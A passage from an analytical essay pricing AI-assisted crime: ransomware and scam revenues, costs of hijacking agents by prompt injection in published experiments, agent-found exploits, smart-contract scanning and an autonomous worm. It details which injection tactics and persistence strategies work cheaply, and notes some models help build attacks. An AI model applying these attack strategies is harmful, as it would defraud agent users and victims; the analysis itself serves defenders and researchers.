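If each theft needs a password and a mule, the number of thefts can't exceed the supply of either. A gang with 10,000 passwords and 100 mules, each good for one transfer like the one above, can make $810,000. If AI helps it steal ten times as many passwords, the gang still makes $810,000, because 100 mules can't handle any more transfers. With another 100 mules and no more passwords, it would make $1.62 million.

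Real criminals have a little more freedom than this. They could use the money they save on passwords to recruit mules, or choose the richest accounts from the larger supply. Theft would then rise, but probably by much less than the number of stolen passwords.

The same reasoning applies to infected computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-spreading program, built for a laboratory network, that runs its AI model on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. In 2010, pay-per-install services charged at most $180 per thousand American computers, so the worm would save a criminal no more than that at those prices. The worm could matter much more for well-defended machines that those services couldn't reach.

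Criminals can also switch to a business that avoids the scarce stage. Ransomware victims send the gang cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse, so the gang doesn't need mules to empty accounts. It does need victims who are willing to pay.

### Ransomware and scams in 2025

The older studies can't show how much this switch has changed. They are about 15 years old, so they predate AI agents, and they cover businesses that researchers could join, buy from or read about. A gang that quietly robs a few companies a year would hardly appear in them. More recent figures come largely from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, and they measure total income rather than how each business works.

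Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but Bashir (2026) reports that their income fell by about 8%, from $892 million to a little over $820 million. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The median payment rose 368% to nearly $60,000.

The reported fall in ransomware income may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total could reach or pass $900 million, slightly more than the year before. Either way, a large increase in claimed attacks brought in almost no extra money. This is consistent with victims' willingness to pay being what limits income, although gangs can exaggerate how many victims they have.

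Victims can suffer losses even when the criminals earn nothing. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Surnow points out that companies lose business and pay legal fees and recovery costs whether or not they pay a ransom. Surnow expects AI to multiply such losses, which could happen even if criminal income stayed flat.

Scams are growing much faster. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis had found at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency scam income for 2025 and expected the total to exceed $17 billion. Its first count for 2024 was $9.9 billion, later revised to $12 billion. The increase is about 40% whether one compares the first counts for each year or the revised 2024 figure with the 2025 projection. In *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, Garcia (2026) attributes many of the fake toll demands texted to Americans to a Chinese-backed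 criminal network.

In many scams the victim sends the money willingly, so the hard part is probably persuasion, which AI makes easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations with payment links to AI vendors made $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest. This is a correlation, and large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. Still, AI can increase crime a lot if it helps with the stage that limits the crime, and the bank-fraud studies don't rule this out.

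Totals for scams are also very uncertain. Thomson Reuters explains that the FBI counts what victims report, while tracing firms count what they can find in public records of cryptocurrency payments. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans lost $80.7 billion in crimes involving cryptocurrency in 2025, about seven times the $11.4 billion that victims reported. The multiple is the same for online crime overall, so the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many victims don't report their losses.

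### What agents would change

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could remove the need for a mule, because no bank can reverse even its first payment. An agent that can draw on a bank account and send cryptocurrency could do the mule's job by turning a reversible payment into an irreversible one. The remaining step, laundering, seems easier than it was in 2011. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 wallets, or about $9 million per wallet. A mule in 2011 was worth slightly less than $10,000. These figures don't compare individuals, because one network can run many wallets, but they suggest that launderers can now handle far larger sums.

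Skill at laundering may still decide who can profit from very large thefts. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that North Korea took about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, and that Chainalysis highlighted how well it launders the proceeds. Most of North Korea's share came from a single $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, so one year's figures are weak evidence of how many other groups could do the same. The issuers of the largest stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze them. Stablecoins made up 63% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*.

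Florêncio and Herley's reasoning about refunds also applies to agents. If a wallet provider promised to repay anyone whose agent was hijacked, dishonest owners could send money to themselves and blame an attacker. The provider could guard against this by delaying or capping agents' payments, which would also make hijacking less profitable. Refusing refunds would protect the provider too, but it wouldn't reduce the thief's income.

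Agents could do some of the work of laundering, such as messaging possible mules or tracking many small transfers. They can't so easily supply a bank account in a real person's name, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. A thief who hijacks an agent that pays by bank transfer therefore has much the same trouble getting the money out as one who steals a password. Someone who makes a shopping agent recommend fake goods still needs a bank that will accept card payments for those goods. An agent that reads private files may give an extortionist better material, but the files' owner still has to agree to pay.

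## Experiments that price the hijacking of an agent

In 2026, three research groups published enough detail about their automated attacks on agents to estimate what a hijacking costs in model fees or computing time. Hijacking a poorly defended agent costs a few dollars or less. The cost rises to between tens of dollars and more than a thousand for a well-defended agent, depending on which model writes the attacks and how soon the attacker gives up. Researchers know much less about what an attacker would earn.

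### Eighty targets and up to 800 attempts each

The most useful prices come from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way of training models to ignore injected instructions. *SecPO* tests this method on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads emails, messages and web pages and acts through tools. Each of the paper's 80 test cases pairs a user's request with an action an attacker wants the agent to take, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended.

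Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, writes the attacks in batches of up to eight injections, and the agent works through the whole task with each injection in place. The attacking model then gets some of the best-scoring injections as examples for its next batch. The search ends with the first batch that contains a success, or after 800 attempts.

Three of the five targets were versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download. One had no defense, one had an earlier defense called Meta-SecAlign, and one had SecPO. Both defenses train the model on pairs of answers, one that ignores an injection and one that obeys it, and reward it for preferring the first. To keep the model useful, both also limit how far training moves it from its original behavior. Meta-SecAlign measures this change against the undefended model's response to the same injected text, which is the behavior that needs to change.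 SecPO measures it against what the undefended model would have done without the injection. SecPO also trains on much stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

| Target | Success rate | Mean attempts per success | Mean cost of a success | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
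| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 70 | $2.68 | $0.91 |

Meta-SecAlign made a successful attack nearly seven times as expensive, but attacks still succeeded in 63 of the 80 cases, compared with 65 for the undefended model. SecPO raised the cost about 40-fold and cut the number of successes to seven. The model with SecPO also did ordinary tasks about as well as before, completing 90.7% of them, compared with 89.7% before.

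### Counting the attempts that fail

These costs exclude cases where the attacker failed. That makes little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the attacker failed in only eight of the 80 cases. It matters more with SecPO, where the attacker failed in 73 and would have paid for those attempts too.

The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of the full cost, which Chen and colleagues do not calculate. Let C be the mean cost of a success, n the mean number of attempts it took, and s the success rate. If every failed case uses all 800 attempts, and an attempt costs the same whether or not it works, then

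cost per successful attack = C + 800 × (C / n) × (1 − s) / s

With SecPO, one attempt costs $34.90 / 227, or about 15 cents, and a failed case costs about $123. The 73 failures come to roughly $9,000 and the seven successes to $244. Dividing the total by seven gives about $1,300 per successful attack.

A sensible attacker would give up on hopeless cases before reaching 800 attempts. Half of the successes against GPT-5.5 came within 29 attempts. An attacker who stopped after 29 attempts on each case would have broken five cases instead of nine, but would have spent a total of about $122, or $24 per success. The last column below shows the results of the same rule for every target.

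| Target | Reported mean cost of a success | Estimated cost per success, stopping at 800 attempts | Estimated cost per success, stopping at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | $0.88 | $7 | $1.10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | $5.92 | $18 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | $34.90 | $1,300 | $300 |
| GPT-5.5 | $8.64 | $340 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.68 | $6 | $2.50 |

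When the cost of failed attacks is included, SecPO makes a successful attack 185 times as expensive as on the undefended model if the attacker always makes 800 attempts, and about 275 times as expensive if the attacker stops early. The reported 40-fold increase therefore understates the defense's effect.

The dollar amounts are uncertain. Seven successes in 80 cases are compatible with a true success rate from 3.6% to 17.2%, which would put the $1,300 figure between about $630 and $3,300. Chen and colleagues don't define what their costs include, though fees for the attacking model are presumably a large part.

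A bigger problem is that the attacking model was expensive. Chen and colleagues have released a version of the attack that uses two cheaper models, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It can run all 80 cases for under $200 even if every attempt fails, compared with about $9,200 implied by the estimate above for the model with SecPO. If the cheaper version found the same seven attacks, each would cost less than $29. It might well find fewer, and the published success rates all come from the expensive version. Still, I trust the ratios between targets much more than the prices.

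How much these costs matter depends on whether a working injection can be reused. In the profit formula, the search for one is a fixed cost if the same text works on thousands of agents, and a marginal cost if each agent needs its own search. The invented attack on agents with wallets assumed a fixed cost of $20,000 and had to reach about 20,200 agents to break even. With a fixed cost of $1,300, it would need to reach only about 1,300. But if the thief had to spend $1,300 on each agent, the attack would lose money, because each hijacked wallet left the thief with only $50.

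The evidence on whether attackers can reuse injections is mixed. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) took injections that had worked on a model and replayed them unchanged against the same model with an added defense. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, depending on the defense. An attacker who adapted the text would do better, and the added defenses lowered the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. *AUTOPI* also tested a ready-made injection from AgentDojo, which succeeded in 10.4% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B but in none of the 41 scenarios in another test set. A criminal would probably have to pay for a new search for working injections when moving to a different kind of agent, but perhaps not for each copy of the same product.

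### Cheap attempts or a trained attacker

Attackers can also spend money before the first attempt, by training a system that writes better injections. Attempts by a trained system and an untrained one differ in cost, so comparing the two at the same number of attempts is misleading. Damianakis and Psounis instead gave each attacker roughly the same computing budget, about 51 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), including training. They tested the attackers against Qwen3.6-35B in 949 AgentDojo scenarios.

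| Attacker | Training (GPU-hours) | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, rewriting one known injection | 0 | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, trying 132 kinds of injection | 0 | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 2 | 14.4 | 32 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | about 78 | 1.8 | 41 | 84.1% |

The experiment in the first row used only three quarters of the budget. The training figure for Climbing the Hill is an estimate, and the comparison counts only part of it toward this benchmark because the trained attacker was also used on a second one.

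PIMiner is cheap to prepare but expensive to run, because its attacking model reads and writes a great deal before each attempt. Climbing the Hill trains a small model by rewarding it for successful injections, which takes far longer but makes each attempt cheap. At these rates, the extra training pays for itself after about 22,000 attempts. An attacker with a few targets would therefore choose PIMiner, while one planning a mass campaign would do better with Climbing the Hill.

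*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of training PIMiner, a system that attacks practice targets, then uses a language model to review the results and record what worked, and where, in a library of strategies. PIMiner draws on this library in later attacks, including those on models it did not attack in training. Building the library cost about $147 at list prices, including $115 for the model that wrote the attacks and about $20 for the models under attack. With a flat-rate subscription for the attacking side, only the $20 remained. Spread over 1,000 later targets, the full $147 adds about 15 cents per target.

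Dividing each attacker's computing time by the number of scenarios it broke gives between 3.5 and 7.5 GPU-minutes per success for all four rows of the table. Even at several dollars per GPU-hour, that is less than a dollar per success. The choice of attacker changes the cost by about a factor of two, compared with more than 100 for the choice of target in the SecPO experiment.

This is even clearer with a harder target, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic that Damianakis and Psounis attacked in 97 scenarios. The ready-made injection succeeded in four of them on the first attempt, or once every 24 runs of the agent. The version of AutoPI that tries 132 kinds of injection succeeded in six, but needed about 44,500 runs, or 7,400 per success. A criminal facing this model would do best by trying the known text once on each agent and moving on, much as the work-averse attacker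 reuses an old exploit. A defender who blocked that one text would have prevented most of the successes.

The trained attackers are also repetitive. More than 99% of the successful injections from Climbing the Hill claimed some kind of authority. Together, its successful injections used 21 of the 34 techniques that Damianakis and Psounis distinguish, compared with 31 for the broader version of AutoPI. Criminals who care only about income will probably also converge on a few techniques.

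### What persistence buys

Model developers and outside testers increasingly report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts. The figures below come from different scenarios, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show the rough range of success rates.

| Target | Attacker | First attempt | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PIMiner | 28.6% | 42.9% after 10 |
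| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind's test | not given | 40% after 150 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AutoPI, 132 kinds of injection | 4.1% | 6.2% after 529 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AutoPI, rewriting one injection | 10.4% | 68.2% after 601 |
| GPT-5.5 | The SecPO experiment | not given | 11.3% after 800 |

The Gemini result comes from a Google DeepMind safety report that Damianakis and Psounis cite. When the attacker was restricted to one family of techniques, it succeeded in 64% of scenarios, up from 40% when it was unrestricted. The unrestricted attacker had evidently spent many of its attempts on less effective methods, so a system can do well against one strong attacker and still have a weakness that the test doesn't reveal.

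As a baseline for human attackers, Wang and colleagues cite a public contest in which people succeeded on 1.0% of first attempts on average. PIMiner's 28.6% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from 21 scenarios released after that contest. PIMiner had an advantage because it had practiced on the same model with other scenarios from the contest. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, it broke only one of the 21 scenarios in ten attempts.

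Repeated attempts help an attacker less than simple probability would suggest. If each attempt on Qwen3.6-35B had an independent 10.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would break more than 99% of the scenarios, yet 601 attempts broke only 68.2%. Some scenarios break quickly, while others resist attack almost indefinitely, sometimes because the model can't carry out the attacker's task at all. An attacker with many possible victims therefore gains more from switching to another than from persisting, but one who needs a particular victim can't switch. Testing standards should account for both kinds of attacker.

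Resistance to injections can also make an agent less useful. On another benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.2% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. But Opus 5 completed 70.0% of a set of harmless tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of that gap to needless refusals.

### What the attacker would gain

All of these studies count an attack as successful when the agent takes a forbidden action, whatever that action is worth. Two other studies look at attacks with an obvious financial motive.

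In Zhang (2025), *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, the attackers are customers who want refunds, free rebookings or other benefits that company policy doesn't allow. Zhang wrote 100 scripts covering ten kinds of customer service and sent them to five models. Two models graded each reply from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counted as a success. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 gave in most often.

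The experiment measured promises rather than payments, because the models saw a single message and had no tools to issue refunds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the replies and were also among the five models tested, so each graded some of its own replies. Zhang's results are useful for comparing types of service but don't show how much money a company would lose.

Cashing out from this kind of fraud is easy, since a refund goes straight to the customer's own card or account and needs no money mule. Each attempt takes a few minutes of typing, or almost no effort if a model does the typing. But the fraud is limited because the company knows who the customer is and can close the account after a few suspicious claims. Anyone who wanted to make a living from it would need a large supply of accounts, which criminals can already buy, as the SIM-card operation with its 49 million accounts shows.

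For trading agents, the gap between damage and profit is very large. *Fake News, Real Crashes* measured about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks by a simple agent that reads news and market data. An attack counted as a success if it changed whether the agent bought, sold or held, or how many shares it traded. False news succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for ordinary prompt injection. The agent's instructions protected it against commands from strangers, but they also told it to act on news, and it couldn't tell which news was false.

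The roughly $10 that an attacker could earn from each deceived agent is only 0.06% of the $16,000 in orders that the agent places. To match the $15,000 earned by the phishing campaign in the earlier example, the attacker would have to deceive about 1,500 agents into placing a total of $24 million of orders in the same direction. Trades on that scale could attract regulators' attention. Someone who wanted to disrupt a market rather than profit from it would not have this difficulty, because the attack itself costs almost nothing.

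How an owner arranges an agent's work can matter more than the size of the model. False reports of events still succeeded 93% of the time against the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better. The success rate fell to 9% when several agents reported to a single agent that made the decision, but only to 74% when the agents debated each other.

### What laboratory targets leave out

None of the laboratory experiments required anyone to move stolen money, which may be the hardest part of a theft. The 80 cases in the SecPO experiment don't include AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the five thefts from small organizations described earlier, the thieves kept about 20% of what they took. At that rate, a thief who spends $300 on a hijacking has to steal at least $1,500 to break even.

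The attackers in these experiments also have information that real attackers usually lack. They know what the user has asked for and what text will surround the injection, and they learn after every attempt whether it worked. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page doesn't know which agents will read it or what their users will want. Criminals can partly make up for this by practicing on their own copy of a product, but the injection may work less well on strangers' agents. These advantages make the laboratory prices too low, but the prices could also be too high, since a skilled person might find a cheaper method that the automated attackers missed.

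Detection would raise the price most for attackers who need many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker. An attacker would go unnoticed 77% of the time over the 26 attempts that a typical success took on the undefended Qwen model, but only 10% of the time over the 227 attempts needed with SecPO. A defense that forces attackers to make more attempts therefore also makes monitoring more effective. But companies can't rely on users to raise the alarm. In another test of the model with SecPO, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

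Model providers can also ban the accounts that attackers use to write injections, or train their models to refuse. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models would not help construct attacks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would. Attackers can download some models like these and run them on their own machines, where providers can't ban them.

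## Experiments that price attacks carried out by agents

Criminals can also use agents as cheap labor. Since 2025, researchers have priced the use of agents to search stolen files, find software flaws, break into networks and run ransomware. The model fees range from under a dollar for one victim to a few thousand dollars for a large search. The best evidence on profit comes from programs that hold cryptocurrency, where a successful attack produces money directly.

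### Searching stolen email

Carlini and colleagues compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a standard tool for spotting leaked data. Both searched the Enron emails, which came from the mailboxes of 150 employees.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole search | $1.50 | $60–$100 |
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of reported passwords that were real | Just under 70% | Over 95% |

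The model found twice as many passwords as the standard tool but cost at least 40 times as much. The researchers calculate that it is the better choice if a password is worth more than $0.40 or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assume that removing false reports costs nothing, which favors the standard tool. They also warn that people emailed passwords far more often around 2002 than they do now, so a modern mailbox would probably yield fewer. A gang that already has more bank passwords than money mules gains almost nothing from another password, even if it costs only 40 cents.

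The model's advantage was larger in some languages other than English. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the standard tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total. The model's count changed by no more than 6%.

Finding blackmail material cost much more. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably work out from the emails that one employee was having an affair, and running it on every mailbox would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. In another test, a model filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3. A real thief would still have failed, because the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient.

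Carlini and colleagues also spent $270 having a model check 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe, so each severe flaw cost $90 to find. To recover that, an attacker would need to make more than 9 cents from every user of the flawed extension, before paying anyone to check the reports and build an exploit. The researchers thought such an attack was probably unprofitable at the time.

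They described three limits on the models of early 2025, and later models have overcome all three. The early models were poor at finding new flaws in popular software, but Claude Mythos Preview has since found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The early models also couldn't build exploits for the flaws in the extensions, but by October 2025 agents were writing working exploits for newly found flaws. Finally, the early models were worse than human experts, but an agent outperformed most of the experts in a test published in December 2025.

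### Scanning smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency according to fixed rules, without a person approving each payment. Many contracts have public code, and a flaw may let an attacker withdraw the money immediately. In a project for Anthropic and the MATS research program, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used simulated blockchains to measure how much agents could steal from such contracts.

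Researchers first tested ten models on copies of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models exploited 207 of them, for $550.1 million in simulated proceeds. That total measures the models' skill, not the profit an attacker could expect, because the researchers had picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable. Among the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, the best agents succeeded on 19, for $4.6 million in simulated proceeds, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. The complexity of a contract's code had almost no relation to the proceeds, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

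To estimate profit, the researchers needed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. They started with 9.4 million contracts that developers had deployed on one blockchain over six months. They kept only tokens with recent trades, public source code and at least $1,000 available to trade against, which left 2,849. On October 3, 2025, GPT-5 examined each contract once, at an average cost of $1.22, and found two new flaws.

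| | Whole scan | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Simulated proceeds | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Gain | $218 | $109 |

The profit is so small that a launderer charging 6% of the proceeds would have taken all of it. The result also depends on only two flaws. If such a scan finds two flaws on average, about one in seven would find none, and the attacker would lose the full $3,476.

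Other people were already looking at both contracts. Xiao and colleagues could not reach either developer. While they were arranging to rescue the money in the first contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A criminal who had run the same scan but reached the first contract after the volunteer would have spent $3,476 to steal about $1,200.

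### What cheaper AI does to the margin

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. The rate is about 75-fold when a score is new and 4.7-fold two years later. The table applies one year of decline at each rate to the cost of the smart-contract scan, keeping the flaws and proceeds the same.

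| Fall in cost | Cost of scan | Cost per flaw | Gain per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (October 2025) | $3,476 | $1,738 | $109 |
| 4.7-fold | $740 | $370 | $1,477 |
| 13-fold | $267 | $134 | $1,713 |
| 75-fold | $46 | $23 | $1,824 |

Even the slowest rate of price decline makes a marginal business very profitable. Further price cuts add little because model fees are by then a small part of the total. A 75-fold fall in price increases the gain per flaw by only $111 more than a 13-fold fall does.

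Cheaper scans also make poorer targets worth attacking. The researchers left out about 20,700 otherwise suitable contracts with less than $1,000 available. If flaws are equally common in those contracts, each would have cost $1,738 to find in 2025, so scanning them would have lost money. After a 13-fold fall in the cost of scanning, it pays if the average flaw yields more than $134. In the Enron search, the same fall would cut the break-even value of a password from 40 cents to 2 or 3 cents.

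Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure comes from mathematics, science and games, so it may not apply exactly to hacking. Estimates also vary widely by task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. But the smart-contract study has some direct evidence of a similar trend. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same budget bought 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier. Two such improvements in a year would cut the cost per exploit 11-fold, even if the price per token did not change.

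The gains in the table assume that only one person runs the scan, but competitors would get the same cheap models. Suppose several attackers scan the same contracts and each is equally likely to reach a flaw first. At the 2025 price, a second attacker would have turned the $218 gain into an average loss of about $1,630 each. At $267 per scan, up to 13 attackers could scan profitably, but with 13, each would make an average of only $17. Competition also reduced the gains of the criminals who guessed dogs' names as passwords.

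A developer could have run the same scan on one contract for $1.22 before releasing it, while an attacker had to scan about 1,400 contracts to find one flaw. If the developers of half the flawed contracts did this, attackers' proceeds would fall by half. Developers who skip the scan are probably also hard to reach, as the developers of both flawed contracts in this study were, so some easy targets will remain.

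Repeat scans would earn less than the first one. The two flaws came from six months' worth of new contracts, so an attacker who kept scanning that blockchain with the same model would find a new flaw about every three months. Those flaws would earn all the rival attackers combined roughly $600 a month. An attacker could earn much more from a flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money, like the one that cost users of the trading service Balancer more than $120 million in November 2025. But other attackers and defenders have the most reason to check those contracts.

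### Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws

A flaw in ordinary software has no balance that an attacker can simply withdraw, so *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) values flaws by their bug bounties, the rewards that organizations pay people for reporting them. It covers 40 flaws from 25 real systems, with bounties of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task, which was to find a flaw without hints, or to exploit or fix a flaw that the researchers had described. The table shows one of the most successful agents for each type of task. It treats the published model costs as totals for all 40 flaws, as their size suggests.

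| Task | Agent | Successes out of 40 | Model cost | Cost per success | Value in bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Codex with o3 | 5 | $123 | $25 | $3,720 |
| Exploit | Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | $63 | $2.30 | Not priced |
| Fix | Codex with o4-mini | 36 | $21 | $0.60 | $14,422 |

Finding the flaw cost the most. Once an agent knew where it was, exploiting or fixing it cost very little. The models tested were from early 2025, and newer ones would do better, but the pattern helps explain why the time just after a flaw becomes public is dangerous. Attackers no longer have to find the flaw, and the owners of affected computers may take months to install a fix that an agent wrote in minutes.

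The bounties don't show that defense is worth four times as much as attack. The agents that fixed flaws had been told what was wrong, while a real defender often has to find the flaw first. Zhang and colleagues also didn't put a price on the harm the exploits could do, which they considered harder to measure.

Bounties give criminals an opportunity cost. Reporting the five flaws that Codex found was worth an average of $744 each, about 30 times the model cost, with no money to launder and no risk of arrest. A criminal who could collect that reward should prefer to exploit the flaw only if it would bring in more. Small projects rarely pay bounties, so this incentive protects them less.

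### Agents against human testers

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, so testers' wages roughly indicate the cost of skilled human attackers. Agents have been cheaper than testers at some tasks for years. *PentestChain* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws at $3.52 per run. Human labor cost about 2.8 times as much.

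The most realistic comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which gave ten professionals and several agents the same access as a student to a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise others that work in parallel. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine real flaws in ten hours and outscored nine of the ten professionals.

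A cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, and outscored half of the ten professionals. Over ten hours it found six real flaws for about $180, or $30 per flaw. The professionals found about seven on average, at roughly $87 per flaw. But the version that outscored nine of the ten cost several times as much as the cheaper one, so it saved little or no money compared with hiring a person.

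Both versions also reported more false flaws than most of the professionals did. A thief would worry more about getting caught, which the experiment did not test because the agents had permission to be on the network and the university's IT staff watched them throughout.

More recent figures favor agents more strongly, though they come from an easier target. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used a practice network deliberately built with flaws. With a harness, which is software that organizes the model's work, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 31 findings for $112.40, or $3.63 each. Without the harness, it confirmed 18 at $8.26 each. The older Opus 4.6 confirmed 27 with the harness for $72.30, so the newest model's four extra findings cost about $10 each. The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, but an attacker who always wants the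 best model may save little.

The paper estimates that a junior tester would need 8 to 16 hours to cover the same network, though nobody ran that test. At $150 an hour, the tester would cost $1,200–$2,400, or 10 to 21 times as much as the agent. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used, the tester would cost only four to nine times as much. Criminals in low-wage countries may pay even less.

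### Ransomware and a self-spreading worm

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that automates what happens after a break-in. A language model surveys the infected machine, picks out the sensitive files, decides whether to steal, lock or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. One complete run used 23,000 tokens, which the researchers price at about $0.70. They tested two models that anyone can download, which on average identified 63% to 69% of the sensitive files. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of eight cases. In the worst case, faulty code could leave files that even the attacker can't restore.

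Ransomware was already cheap, so a gang might save more by doing without the people who supply it. Qilin's operators keep 15–20% of each ransom, or $9,000–$12,000 of a $60,000 payment. An affiliate with its own agent might keep that money, but it would also have to get into the victim's network, negotiate and collect the payment, none of which the prototype did.

Raz and colleagues expect lower costs to make small victims worth extorting. The arithmetic is plausible. If each run costs 70 cents and each infected American computer costs 18 cents, as it did in 2010, an attacker would spend $880 on 1,000 victims, which a single $1,000 payment would cover. The attacker would still need to persuade that victim to pay, and probably help them buy cryptocurrency.

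The worm built by Guan and colleagues automates the break-in as well. They released it 15 times on a test network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives 73.8% of the network, but that is the share of machines on which the worm had found the flaw, which averaged 31.3.) The worm also read public descriptions of flaws published after its model's training ended, and used them to break into machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

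These conditions strongly favored the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Even so, the worm needed about five days to compromise half the network, which would give an alert owner time to respond.

The worm's marginal cost is zero only in the sense that the attacker receives no bill. The worm needs powerful graphics processors to run its model, and only five of the 33 machines had them. An attacker who controls such a machine could sell its computing time or use it for something else, so running the worm on it has an opportunity cost.

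### How much cheap break-ins add to a gang's income

A ransomware gang that pays a person $2,400 for each break-in, the top of the range in the comparison above, could replace that person with an agent that costs $112. If 28.8% of victims pay and a typical payment is $60,000, as in the 2025 figures, the gang takes in an average of $17,280 per victim, and the agent raises its profit per victim by about 15%, from $14,880 to $17,168. Better backups could bring that profit back down to about $14,880 by reducing the share of victims who pay to 25%.

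The gang would gain more if a shortage of skilled people had been limiting its attacks, because it could then attack many more victims for the same money. But the ransomware totals for 2025 suggest that more attacks don't reliably bring in more ransom. Each attack also leaves evidence. If one attack in 10,000 led to an arrest that the criminal would have paid $100,000 to avoid, the risk would cost $10 per attack, about 14 times the model fees for a run of the ransomware prototype.

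## Prices and talk in markets for attacks

Criminals advertise attack tools to one another, and software companies pay researchers to report weaknesses before criminals use them. Hijacking an agent now has a price in both markets. Most of these prices are low, but a low price can mean several things.

### Tools for hijacking agents

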